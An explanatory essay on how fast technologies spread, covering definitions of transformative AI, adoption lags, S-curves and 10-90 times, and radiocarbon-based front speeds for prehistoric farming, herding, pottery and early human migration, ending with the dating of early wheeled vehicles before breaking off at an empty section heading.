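# How fast technologies spread, from prehistory to AI, and why some transitions change more than others

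## What it means for a technology to spread

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other people, firms and places. Archaeologists study it through dated finds, such as the earliest traces of farming at sites across Europe. Economists study it through sales figures, censuses and counts of things like telephones. Both kinds of work bear on how long a transformative AI system would take to change life everywhere if it existed tomorrow, because past technologies are the closest thing we have to evidence. But the question of how long a technology took to spread has several correct answers, and a forecaster who uses the wrong one can be off by a factor of ten or more.

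### When the clock starts

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

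- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It can drive the transition directly, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

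Most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI imagined too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars.

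The short definition makes it hard to time the spread. If AI counts as transformative only once it has brought about a transition, some of the time it took to spread has passed before the label applies. The test based on jobs and wages avoids this problem. A system could be capable of doing half the world's paid work before it had a single customer, and it makes sense to measure the spread from the date it gained that capability. Muehlhauser made a similar distinction in a footnote about Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact by then, only that the impact would be more or less locked in.

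### Three intervals

"Spread time" can mean the time from a technology's invention to its first use elsewhere, from first use to majority use, or from majority use to the reorganisation of work around it. The electrification of American factories shows how much these intervals can differ.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. Manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983), but factories continued to rely on steam for a generation. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1900. Their share passed one half around 1919 and reached about 78% in 1929.

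Even a factory that had switched to electricity could look much as it had before. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines. Early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The bigger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could build single-storey factories laid out in the order of the work.

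David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the effect in the national figures. Output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute much of the delay to steam-era factories that still worked and were unprofitable to scrap. They also attribute part of the surge to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended, so electricity does not explain all of it.

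Electricity, then, took about a year to enter American factories, some 36 years to supply most of their power, and 40 or more to remake them. The last figure is the relevant one for a transition on the scale Karnofsky had in mind, but it is also the hardest to measure, because nobody counts reorganised workplaces.

### Adoption lag and intensity of use

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere and its first use in a given country or region. In *How do new technologies diffuse?* (2026), WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives average lags of almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the cellphone. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates an average of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries. Lags near the slow end of its estimates were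 ten times as long as those near the fast end.

These numbers are estimates from a model, and few come from records of a technology's first use. Comin and Mestieri start from curves of use over time, such as telephone lines relative to the size of each country's economy. The curves have much the same shape from country to country, but their positions differ. In the model, a curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means it was used less once it arrived.

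That vertical difference is the intensity of use, meaning how many potential users in a place use a technology and how much they use it. An earlier review, *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013), separates these two parts with the example of payment cards. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder. A survey that asks only whether a firm has adopted a technology counts a firm where one employee uses it the same as a firm where everybody does.

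Generative AI shows why adoption lag and intensity of use should be measured separately. According to WIPO, people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. Measured by adoption lag alone, the technology had finished spreading by the end of that year. Countries still differ in how intensively they use it, and such differences can be large even for old technologies. In the 2017 estimates, non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western countries did.

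Lags in intensity can also be measured in years, which makes them easier to compare across technologies. The usage lag is the time since a leading country, usually the United States, last had the level of use that another country has now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years, although electric power had reached Uruguay long before.

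For the distant past, researchers can often establish only whether a technology was present. Comin and Mestieri describe data sets that score each territory 1 or 0 for a dozen technologies in 1000 BC and again at the start of the Common Era. Figures like these are best compared with modern adoption lags. Comparing them with modern figures for majority use would make the ancient technologies seem to have spread faster than they did.

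### The S-curve and the 10–90 time

Between first use and saturation, adoption commonly follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches traced the pattern in 1957 for hybrid corn in American states. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

f(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level of use in year t, and K is the ceiling that use approaches. The midpoint t0 is the year when use reaches half of K, and r sets how steep the curve is.

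One way to derive this formula is to assume that people learn of a technology only from those who already have it, much as an infection spreads. New adoption then depends on both the number of users who can pass the word on and the number of non-users left to hear it, which gives a growth rate of r × f × (1 − f/K). Growth is slow early on because there are few users, and slow at the end because there are few non-users left. But other mechanisms produce the same curve. For example, firms may all know about a machine but buy it at different times because it becomes profitable for some of them sooner. A good fit to the curve therefore does not show what held adoption back, and many technologies do not fit it well.

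The 10–90 time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use. To derive it, set f(t) to 0.1K. Then 1 + exp(−r(t − t0)) must equal 10, so exp(−r(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/r. Setting f(t) to 0.9K gives exp(−r(t − t0)) = 1/9, and so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. The difference between the two dates is

10–90 time = 2 ln(9)/r = ln(81)/r ≈ 4.4/r

Suppose 80% of a country's dairy farms eventually buy a milking machine, with r = 0.2 per year and a midpoint of 1950. The 10–90 time is 4.4/0.2, or about 22 years. It runs from 1939, when 8% of farms have the machine (10% of the ceiling), to 1961, when 72% do (90% of the ceiling).

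The measured time depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. On this same curve, going from 10% to 25% of the ceiling takes five and a half years, going from 10% to 50% takes 11, and going from 1% to 99% takes 46. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) criticized the researcher Benjamin Sovacool for measuring a set of supposedly rapid energy transitions only to 25% of the market, when the slower historical cases in the comparison were measured to 50%. They estimated that this difference alone halved the times for Sovacool's cases.

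Their second objection was that sales figures count only new purchases, while the air over a city depends on all the cars on the road. When regulation brought catalytic converters to American cars, every new car had one in less than a year, but it took 10 years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one, and 20 years for 98%.

The 10–90 time also leaves out the years before a technology reaches 10% adoption. For 16 energy technologies, Grubler and colleagues cite an average of 22 years from early commercial production to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Those years count as much as the steep part of the curve for someone who wants to know how long a new invention will take to matter.

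For a young technology, the hardest parameter to estimate is the ceiling, K. Long before the midpoint, the logistic function is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth at rate r. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of r, but they cannot show whether adoption will level off soon at a low ceiling or decades later at a high one. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a few years of AI adoption data is in effect assuming the ceiling. The 10–90 time is measured relative to that ceiling, so it can be very short even for a gadget that stalls at 5% of households.

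### Front speed, migration and imitation

There are no counts of adopters from the Stone Age, so archaeologists measure spread by distance. Front speed is the average distance the edge of a spreading population or practice advances each year. To estimate it for farming, researchers plot radiocarbon dates for the earliest farming at many sites against each site's distance from a proposed origin. Earlier studies cited in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) put the speed for Europe at about 1 km a year. At that speed, farming would take about 2,000 years to reach a place 2,000 km from the origin. Front speed therefore describes how adoption lags vary with distance, but it doesn't measure how many of the people behind the front were farming.

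A front can move through migration or imitation. In migration, which archaeologists call demic diffusion, the people who have a practice move and multiply. In imitation, or cultural diffusion, their neighbours learn it. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, Fort (2015) distinguishes the two by whether the new farmers were descendants of farmers from elsewhere or local hunter-gatherers who had acquired crops, animals and know-how from neighbouring farmers. Real cases usually involve both.

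How a technology spreads matters to forecasters because each mechanism limits speed differently. A technology carried by migration can spread no faster than families grow and resettle. The speed of imitation depends on how often people meet and how hard the practice is to learn. Software that anyone with an internet connection can open doesn't depend on migration, which is one reason to be careful about using prehistoric rates to forecast the spread of AI.

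### The eras compared

The cases come from five broad eras. The dates are rough, and some of them are in dispute.

| Era | Rough dates | What spread | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human migrations | Main expansion beyond Africa within about the last 70,000 years | Modern humans and their tools | Dated sites, DNA |
| Farming | From about 12,000 years ago in the Near East; across Europe about 9,000 to 5,500 years ago | Crops and herds; also pottery, which is older than farming in East Asia | Dated sites, DNA |
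| Bronze Age crafts | About 3500 to 1200 BC in the Near East | Wheeled vehicles, the potter's wheel | Surviving objects, images, traces of manufacture |
| Industry | From the 1700s | Steam, railways, the telegraph, electricity, cars | Censuses, trade and company records |
| Information technology | From the 1940s | Computers, video games, mobile phones, generative AI | Sales, surveys, usage data |

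Timelines of technology usually show the time between one invention and the next, which is different from the time each invention takes to spread. Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) puts 2.4 million years between the first stone tools and the control of fire, and 66 years between the first aeroplane flight and the Moon landing. Such gaps strongly suggest that invention has accelerated. But each invention could still take decades to reach most of its users, so measuring the speed of spread requires separate evidence.

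To get from these definitions to an estimate for AI, a forecaster first decides which interval to use, measures it from dated finds or adoption records, and makes figures from different eras comparable. The forecaster then judges how deeply each transition changed life and measures how far AI has already spread. After these steps, the forecaster can pick the past cases that most resemble AI and build an estimate from them.

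## Measuring the spread of people, farming and pottery from dated sites

The spread of farming into Europe is the standard case for measuring front speed, because archaeologists have dated hundreds of early farming sites between the Near East and the Atlantic. They date seeds and bones from these sites by measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. A plant or animal stops taking in carbon when it dies, and its carbon-14 then decays at a known rate, so the amount left shows how long ago it died. Researchers plot the dates against distance from a proposed origin, fit a straight line, and calculate the speed from its slope. Nobody knows the exact origin, so researchers try several candidates and prefer the one whose line fits best.

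Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza made the first estimate of this kind in 1971, using 53 sites. They measured distances from four early farming sites in the Near East, including Jericho, and the resulting speeds averaged about 1 km a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, repeated the analysis with 735 sites. They tested ten plausible origins and 25 points on a grid as starting points, and concluded that farming advanced at 0.6–1.3 km a year. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

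The choice of sites affects the estimated speed of farming's spread. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza left out the Alps and the far north, where farming arrived late because it had to adapt to harsher conditions. When Pinhasi and colleagues measured both sets of sites in the same way, they got 0.8–1.3 km a year for Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza's 53 sites and 0.7–1.1 km a year for the 735 sites.

The straight line describes Europe as a whole well, with no overall speeding up or slowing down, but there were long pauses along the way. Farmers had reached Cyprus by about 8200 BC, and they had boats. Yet farming took almost another 1,000 years to reach Crete, the next island along, a delay that Pinhasi and colleagues call a puzzle.

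Farming also began at each place some time before the earliest evidence archaeologists have found there. If this gap is 200 years everywhere, the whole line shifts by 200 years and its slope stays the same. The gap distorts the estimated speed only if it changes with distance, for instance because excavators have searched one end of the route much more thoroughly than the other.

### How one set of sites gives two speeds

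The speed estimated from the 735 sites depends on which variable the fitted line predicts. Using the shortest distances over the Earth's surface from Abu Madi, the southernmost candidate origin, Pinhasi and colleagues got 0.71 km a year when they predicted distance from date and 1.04 km a year when they predicted date from distance.

Regressing distance on date gives a different speed from regressing date on distance, because a fitted line minimises the errors in the variable it predicts. The first treats the dates as exact and attributes all the scatter to distance, while the second does the reverse. Suppose a front moved at 1 km a year and every date is off by a random few centuries. In a regression of date on distance, the errors cancel out and the slope is right. In a regression of distance on date, the errors stretch the points along the time axis, so the same journey seems to have taken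 longer and the estimated speed is too low.

The size of the difference follows from the scatter. Write r for the correlation between date and distance, and s(d) and s(t) for the standard deviations of the distances and the dates. Then:

Speed from distance on date = r × s(d)/s(t)

Speed from date on distance = (1/r) × s(d)/s(t)

The first speed is therefore r² times the second. For Abu Madi, r was 0.827, so r² is 0.68, and 0.68 × 1.04 gives 0.71. If every site lay exactly on the line, r would be 1 and the two speeds would be equal.

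Distances between sites are easy to measure, while dates have several kinds of error, so regressing date on distance is usually better. Jerardino, Fort and colleagues (2014) choose it for this reason in *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition*. But the distances aren't exact either, because farmers did not travel in straight lines. Reduced major axis regression is a compromise that leaves out r and estimates the speed as s(d)/s(t), which would give 0.86 km a year for these sites.

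The choice of route and the use of calibrated dates matter about as much. Routes that go around most of the Mediterranean are longer, which raises the estimated speeds from Çayönü, in south-east Turkey, to 0.85 and 1.22 km a year. Because the carbon-14 content of the atmosphere has varied, researchers calibrate raw radiocarbon ages against tree rings and similar records. This lowers the range for the longer routes to 0.7–1.1 km a year.

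Each of the fits to uncorrected dates has a published margin of error of 0.04 to 0.06 km a year, much smaller than the differences between the fits. Quoting the speed of European farming as 0.71 ± 0.04 km a year therefore greatly overstates how well we know it.

### Why farmers advanced at about 1 km a year

Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the speed with a model that biologists already used for genes and animals, the wave of advance. It needs only three facts about a farming population:

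- a, the rate at which it grows per year when land is plentiful
- m, its mobility: the average of the squared distance that people move in a generation
- T, the length of a generation in years

At the edge of the farmed area the population is thin and land is available, so the population grows at rate a. People also resettle in random directions. More people move out of crowded places than into them, because more people live there, so the population spreads outwards. The rate of this movement depends on the diffusion coefficient D, which equals m/4T.

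To get the speed, suppose that the density of farmers falls off with distance x beyond the edge as exp(−kx), where a larger k means a sharper edge. Births add to the density at any fixed point at a rate a, and random movement adds to it at a rate Dk². A front that keeps its shape while it advances at speed v raises the density at a fixed point at a rate kv. The two sides must balance:

kv = a + Dk², so v = a/k + Dk

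This speed is lowest when k = √(a/D), which gives v = 2√(aD). A population that starts from a limited area eventually spreads at this minimum speed. Substituting D = m/4T gives v = √(am/T).

That formula is too fast for humans, because it lets people move on as soon as they are born. Real children stay with their parents until they grow up. Fort and Méndez worked out the correction in 1999, and it divides the speed by 1 + aT/2:

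v = √(am/T) / (1 + aT/2)

Suppose the population grows at 0.032 (3.2%) a year, mobility is 1,544 km² per generation (a typical move of about 39 km), and a generation lasts 32 years. The top of the formula is then √(0.032 × 1,544/32), or about 1.24, and the bottom is 1 + (0.032 × 32)/2, or about 1.51. Dividing the two gives a speed of about 0.8 km a year. Without the delay while children grow up, the speed would be 1.24 km a year, so the delay slows the front by about a third.

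Part of the model's appeal is that researchers take these numbers from records of pre-industrial populations rather than tuning them to fit the archaeology. *The Neolithic spread in Europe* (Fort 2025) illustrates the growth rate with settlers on the islands between Australia and Tasmania, whose numbers rose by 2.6% a year in the nineteenth century. Using that rate in the example instead of 3.2% lowers the speed only from 0.82 to 0.79 km a year. Mobility has a larger effect, with the speed in the example rising from 0.63 to 0.98 km a year across the range that Pinhasi and colleagues consider realistic, 900 to 2,200 km² per generation. When they vary all three inputs, they get 0.6–1.1 km a year, which largely overlaps the observed 0.6–1.3.

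### Did the farmers move, or did the foragers learn?

The overlap shows that migration could have carried farming across Europe at the observed speed, but foragers copying their neighbours might have produced the same speed. In 2005 no model of such copying matched the archaeological record, which Pinhasi and colleagues counted in favour of migration.

Fort (2012), in *Synthesis between demic and cultural diffusion in the Neolithic transition in Europe*, then combined both mechanisms in one model. He attributed about 40% of the front's speed to imitation, leaving 60% for migration. For example, if migration alone would have moved the front at 0.6 km a year, and it actually moved at 1 km a year, imitation accounts for the other 0.4 km. These percentages don't measure ancestry, so the proportion of farmers who descended from foragers could be quite different.

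A single split for the whole continent also hides regional differences, so in 2015 Fort used 918 sites to map the speed place by place and compared the map with three models. Migration alone gave speeds of 0.68–1.48 km a year, and migration with imitation gave up to about 3 km a year. Imitation alone gave only 0.03–0.66 km a year, because foragers in this model learn from nearby farmers and nobody carries the practice further. Farming had spread slowly in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea, so Fort concluded that foragers there had taken it up themselves. It had spread faster in the Balkans and central Europe, where he concluded that migration played a large role.

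The inference from a slow front to imitation is weak, because migration can be slow too. In *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, Isern, Fort and Vander Linden (2012) had already explained the slowdown towards the North Sea by competition for space. Judging by the density of forager sites, more foragers lived there, so incoming farmers found less free land and the farming population grew more slowly. In a review of how agriculture spread, Fort (2026) also judges that competition for space explains the inland slowdown reasonably well.

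Scandinavia is an even clearer counterexample. Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018), in *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, measured a front speed of 0.44–0.66 km a year there from 63 sites. Under the 2015 reading, that speed would have implied imitation alone. But this time they estimated population growth from the archaeological dates instead of modern records, and allowed for marriages between farmers and foragers. They found that migration was the main driver, and that imitation and intermarriage accounted for less than half of the speed under all but extreme assumptions.

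Ancient DNA can help with this problem because migrants bring their ancestry with them, whereas ideas can spread without it. LaPolice and colleagues simulated individual farmers and foragers who move, marry, die and sometimes learn from each other. Within realistic limits, changing how often foragers learned to farm had almost no effect on the speed of the front but a large effect on ancestry. A learning rate of about 0.1% a year best matched the ancestry of 618 people who lived in Europe between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. At that rate, about one farmer in a thousand at the front converts a forager each year, which adds only about 0.5% to the front's speed, far below Fort's 40%.

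Ancestry is so sensitive because small contributions from local converts compound. Suppose the advance had 20 stages, and at each stage a tenth of the farmers at the front were local converts. By the last stage, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the original farmers' ancestry would be left, even though people from farming families had done most of the moving at every stage. In the simulations, too, migration drove the front over a wide range of learning rates, yet the original farmers' ancestry hardly spread. Evidence that a new practice arrived without a change in ancestry therefore does not show that imitation set the pace.

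In Europe the ancestry did change. The estimated learning rate stayed low when LaPolice and colleagues changed the map, the mortality rates and the period of the DNA samples. A separate analysis of one maternal lineage, *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, also points to a low intensity of cultural transmission. The 0.5% estimate is based on more information than the 40% figure and is the better guide to the continent as a whole.

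The overall pattern in Europe is a poor guide to some parts of the continent. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied the DNA of 112 people from the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. In most of Europe, ancestry from Anatolian farmers replaced 70–100% of local ancestry. In these wetlands, about half of the forager ancestry survived, and it lasted some 3,000 years longer than in most of the continent. All 43 men from the early and middle part of the farming period had male lineages typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Most likely, women from farming communities joined forager communities and brought knowledge of farming with them, so farming would have spread there through both migration and imitation.

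The same region shows that the speed of a front is a poor guide to how heavily people used a new technology. Farmers settled the fertile soils in the south around 5500 BC, but people in the wetlands just to the north did not fully take up farming until around 4200 BC. Even then, they continued to hunt, fish and gather for more than a thousand years.

Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated farming's spread along the inland route from Anatolia to central Europe under six scenarios and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. In the best-fitting scenario, farmers and foragers mixed little when farmers first arrived in a place and more over later generations. If so, most of the contact came too late to speed up the front. The simulations also required about 2% of farmers' moves to be very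 long, averaging 800 km. Without them, farmers almost never reached all the sampled places in time. The smooth average of 1 km a year may therefore come partly from rare long journeys, with the land in between filling up later.

Outside Europe, the best-known comparison is the arrival of sheep and cattle in southern Africa about 2,000 years ago. Jerardino and colleagues fitted a line to 17 dates from 13 sites, starting from a cave in Namibia where people kept sheep or goats by about 280 BC. Herding spread south at 1.4–3.3 km a year, roughly twice the speed of farming in Europe. In Fort's combined model, herding could spread this fast only if imitation contributed more than migration, so they concluded that foragers had mostly acquired animals and skills from their neighbours. This is also plausible because a forager could take up herding without giving up much. In the twentieth century, some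 Kalahari foragers kept small flocks of goats and still lived mainly on wild food.

The evidence is much thinner than in Europe, though. With so few dates, the researchers quoted 80% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. An earlier analysis of four of the sites, all within about 500 km of each other, found a slower speed. Greater mobility could also explain the faster spread, because in the wave-of-advance formula, quadrupling mobility doubles the speed.

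### The first people, and fire

The method works less well for the first *Homo sapiens* to leave Africa. Radiocarbon dating works only back to about 50,000 years ago, and the methods that go further often have errors of thousands of years. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* puts the expansion from Africa through the Middle East into Eurasia at between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. The eastern Mediterranean is about 4,000 km from the Atlantic coast of Portugal, so a steady advance over the full 20,000 years would have averaged 0.2 km a year. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the 20,000 years include pauses and uncertainty about the dates, and people may have done the travelling in a small part of that time.

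The speed at which people spread to Australia is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain dates, and the uncertainty is about as large as the difference. People were in Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and some archaeologists argue for 65,000. The route from the Horn of Africa along southern Asia is well over 10,000 km long. If people set out 60,000 years ago and arrived 50,000 years ago, they averaged a little over 1 km a year, much like the farmers who spread across Europe. If they arrived 55,000 years ago, they went twice as fast. An arrival 65,000 years ago would be earlier than the departure, so either one of the dates is wrong or an earlier group made the journey.

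The peopling of the Americas is recent enough to date by radiocarbon, and Jerardino and colleagues note that researchers have applied regression to it. The natural data set is the Clovis culture, whose distinctive stone spear points appear across much of North America within a few centuries around 13,000 years ago. A front that crossed 4,000 km in 400 years would have moved at 10 km a year, about ten times as fast as farming in Europe. But if dating errors made an 800-year spread look like 400, the true speed would be only half that. There is also good evidence that people lived in the Americas before Clovis, so the dates may reflect how fast they copied a spear point from one another rather than how fast migrants moved into empty land.

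Archaeologists cannot calculate a front speed for fire, because a regression needs a single origin and dates whose errors are small compared with the time the spread took, and the record of fire provides neither. Lightning also starts fires, so excavators have to show that people controlled the ones they find. People could have kept natural fires going long before they knew how to light one, and separate groups could have learned the skill independently, or lost it. Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa contains ash and burnt bone about a million years old, but traces of fire become common only from around 400,000 years ago. These dates suggest a gap of several hundred thousand years between the first known use and common use, though some of that gap may be due to poor preservation, since ash disperses easily.

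### Pottery among hunter-gatherers

Pottery is a better test of how fast knowledge can travel, because it survives well and many of its early makers were not farmers. Hunter-gatherers in East Asia made the first pots by hand before the end of the last ice age, many thousands of years before the potter's wheel. An earlier estimate put pottery's average speed of spread across Eurasia at 0.2–1.2 km a year.

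Dolbunova, Lucquin and colleagues (2022), in *The transmission of pottery technology among prehistoric European hunter-gatherers*, studied one part of that journey, across the plain between the Caspian Sea and the Baltic. They examined pieces of 1,226 vessels from 156 sites. The obvious material to date was burnt food stuck to the inside of the pots, but it often came from fish. Fish can contain old carbon from the water, which makes a pot look centuries older than it is. They instead dated bone and charcoal found with the pots at selected sites. They measured distance along the easiest routes from a site in western Siberia and used the compromise regression described above.

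Pottery appeared north of the Caspian shortly before 5900 BC. It then spread more than 3,000 km to the Baltic in three to four centuries, at 6–10 km a year. The table shows how long each measured front would take to cover 1,000 km.

| What spread | Speed (km a year) | Years to cover 1,000 km | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Europe | 0.6–1.3 | 770–1,670 | Pinhasi and colleagues |
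| Farming, Scandinavia | 0.44–0.66 | 1,520–2,270 | Fort and colleagues |
| Herding, southern Africa | 1.4–3.3 | 300–710 | Jerardino and colleagues |
| Pottery, Eurasia as a whole | 0.2–1.2 | 830–5,000 | Earlier estimate cited by Dolbunova and colleagues |
| Hunter-gatherer pottery, eastern Europe | 6–10 | 100–170 | Dolbunova and colleagues |

The two pottery figures differ by at least a factor of five. The continental average includes every pause along the way and assumes a single origin, although people may have invented pottery more than once. The regional figure describes a fast stretch across flat country with many rivers. Pottery could be used as a precedent for either rapid or slow spread, depending on the figure chosen, so any comparison between technologies has to use similar distances.

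Dolbunova and colleagues argue that the regional speed was too high for migration, and that knowledge of pottery must have passed between communities that were already in contact. As a rough check, the wave-of-advance formula, with the growth rate and generation length used earlier, implies that even 6 km a year would require people to move about 290 km in a typical generation, compared with 39 km for farmers. Fort and colleagues point out that however fast a population grows, it cannot advance further in a generation than its longest moves. This limits farmers travelling overland to about 3 km a year, and pottery spread at least twice as fast.

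But these limits apply to farmers on foot. Farming spread extremely fast along the western Mediterranean, which Fort explains by moves of about 300 km per generation. Migrating potters would have needed to move almost exactly that far to spread pottery as fast as it did. The speed of pottery therefore makes migration unlikely but does not rule it out, because hunter-gatherers often ranged widely and the sites on the plain lay mostly along rivers.

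The pots provide separate evidence of how pottery spread. Their shapes, decoration and manufacture are similar at sites within about 250 km of each other, and the similarity disappears beyond about 500 km. At the measured speed, pottery spread roughly 250 km in a generation, which is consistent with each generation teaching the next group along. The styles also blend into one another from site to site. If one expanding people had carried pottery and then split up, the styles would look more like the branches of a family tree. The few human genomes from the western part of the area suggest that people there moved less than other prehistoric Europeans.

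Dolbunova and colleagues suggest another possibility, that women made the pots and moved to their husbands' communities when they married. The potters would then have migrated one at a time, while the population as a whole stayed where it was. Like the farmer women of the Rhine and Meuse, they would have taught their skills to the people they joined.

Knowledge of pottery probably spread across this plain faster than people migrated, but the farming record suggests that this isn't a general rule. In Fort's models of European farming, imitation alone is slower than migration. The difference is probably that farming was harder to take up. Clay was easy to find, people could learn to make pots at home from relatives, and residues show that they cooked the same fish, game and plants their ancestors had eaten before pottery. A forager who wanted to farm needed seed, animals and suitable land,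 and had to stay near the fields until the harvest.

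## Dating wheeled vehicles and the potter's wheel from ambiguous finds

Archaeologists have only a few dozen finds from which to date the first wheeled vehicles, and they disagree about where those vehicles originated. Most of the finds are drawings, clay models or ruts in the soil, so archaeologists have to argue that each one is evidence of a wagon. Mischka (2011), in *The Neolithic burial sequence at Flintbek LA 3, north Germany*, graded 36 finds and groups of finds by how certain the vehicle and the date are. Only ten are definite evidence of a vehicle and have a secure scientific date, and only three of those are certainly older than 3100 BC. These three come from Bronocice in Poland, Flintbek in Germany and the marshes near Ljubljana in Slovenia.

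| Find | Evidence | Date (BC) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronocice, Poland | Drawing of a wagon on a pot | 3631–3380 | The date is for a cattle bone, not the pot |
| Uruk, Iraq | Signs on clay tablets | 3641–3370 | The signs may not show wagons |
| Flintbek, Germany | Cart tracks under a burial mound | 3420–3385 | The narrow range depends on a statistical model |
| Ljubljana Marshes, Slovenia | Wooden wheel and axle | 3357–3116 | Little doubt, because the date is for the wood itself |
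| Carpathian Basin | Box-shaped clay vessels | 3650–3350 | Some may not represent vehicles |
| Ukraine | Clay models that may have had wheels | Before 3500 | Both the wheels and the dates are uncertain |

*The earliest evidence of wheeled vehicles in Europe and the Near East* (Bakker, Kruk and colleagues, 1999) gives the Polish and Iraqi dates. At Uruk, the dated material came from a layer that had moved from its original position, so it may not be the same age as the tablets. *Transforming Technical Know-how in Time and Space* (Klimscha, 2017) reports that some specialists also doubt that the signs show wagons. The earliest undisputed wheel models from Upper Mesopotamia date from about 3100 BC, so without the signs, the Mesopotamian record starts at least 270 years later.

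The date range for Flintbek is only 35 years because Mischka dated 32 samples from layers whose order was already known. A burial cannot be older than the grave beneath it, so the order of the layers rules out part of each sample's range. Bronocice has a single date, with a range of about 250 years.

### The copper-mine theory

One theory dates the invention of the wheel to as early as 3900 BC. In *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024) argue that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains invented it to move ore. In their account, the miners first rolled loads on loose logs. Each log had to be carried back to the front after the load passed over it, which was difficult in a narrow tunnel. So the miners cut sockets into the bottom of the container to hold the logs in place, and later carved away the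 middle of each log to leave a thin axle with a wheel at each end.

A thinner axle makes the cart easier to push. Let W be the weight of the cart without its wheels, μ the coefficient of friction between axle and socket, and q the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel. The force needed to push the cart is then

P = μWq / √(1 + μ²(1 − q²))

If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.3, a plain roller (q = 1) takes a push equal to 30% of the cart's weight. With an axle one-tenth as thick as the wheel (q = 0.1), the push falls to about 3%. Alacoque and colleagues used this formula in a design program that started from a roller. The program reached two wheels on a thin axle through many small changes, each of which made the cart easier to push.

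The simulation makes gradual invention more plausible, but it cannot show where or when the invention happened, because friction works the same way outside the Carpathians. The theory's argument that it happened in the mines depends on more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled carts, which Alacoque and colleagues attribute to the Boleráz culture of the Carpathian region. The mugs show no harness, and some have a basketry-like pattern, which would suit an ore cart that people pushed by hand.

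This evidence is weak. The culture had formed by 3600 BC, but individual mugs could be a couple of centuries younger. Mischka lists the box-shaped Boleráz vessels only as hypothetical vehicles, and at least one has cattle figures attached, which suggests that animals pulled whatever it represented. Nobody has found direct evidence of rollers in the region. An invention around 3900 BC is still possible, but no surviving vehicle is nearly that old.

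### What the number of finds measures

Klimscha's database contains 4,914 finds that may show animals pulling vehicles, ploughs or sledges before about 2000 BC. The number of finds from the fourth and early third millennia rises steeply in the 34th century BC, like the start of an S-curve. But Klimscha warns that burial customs and soil conditions could have produced this shape. People in northern Germany and Denmark built mounds that protected ruts from later ploughing, and people north of the Black Sea put wagons in graves. About 79% of finds of real vehicles come from graves.

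One site can also distort the count. More than 3,000 of the finds are from Harappa, a city in what is now Pakistan, where people made large numbers of small clay carts. Harappa may have had no more real carts per person than a city without this custom. Only 5.9% of all the finds are linked to a radiocarbon date, so even the timing of the rise is uncertain. The database is evidence of where people had wheels, but not of how many used them, so nobody can calculate a 10–90 time from it.

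### One invention or several?

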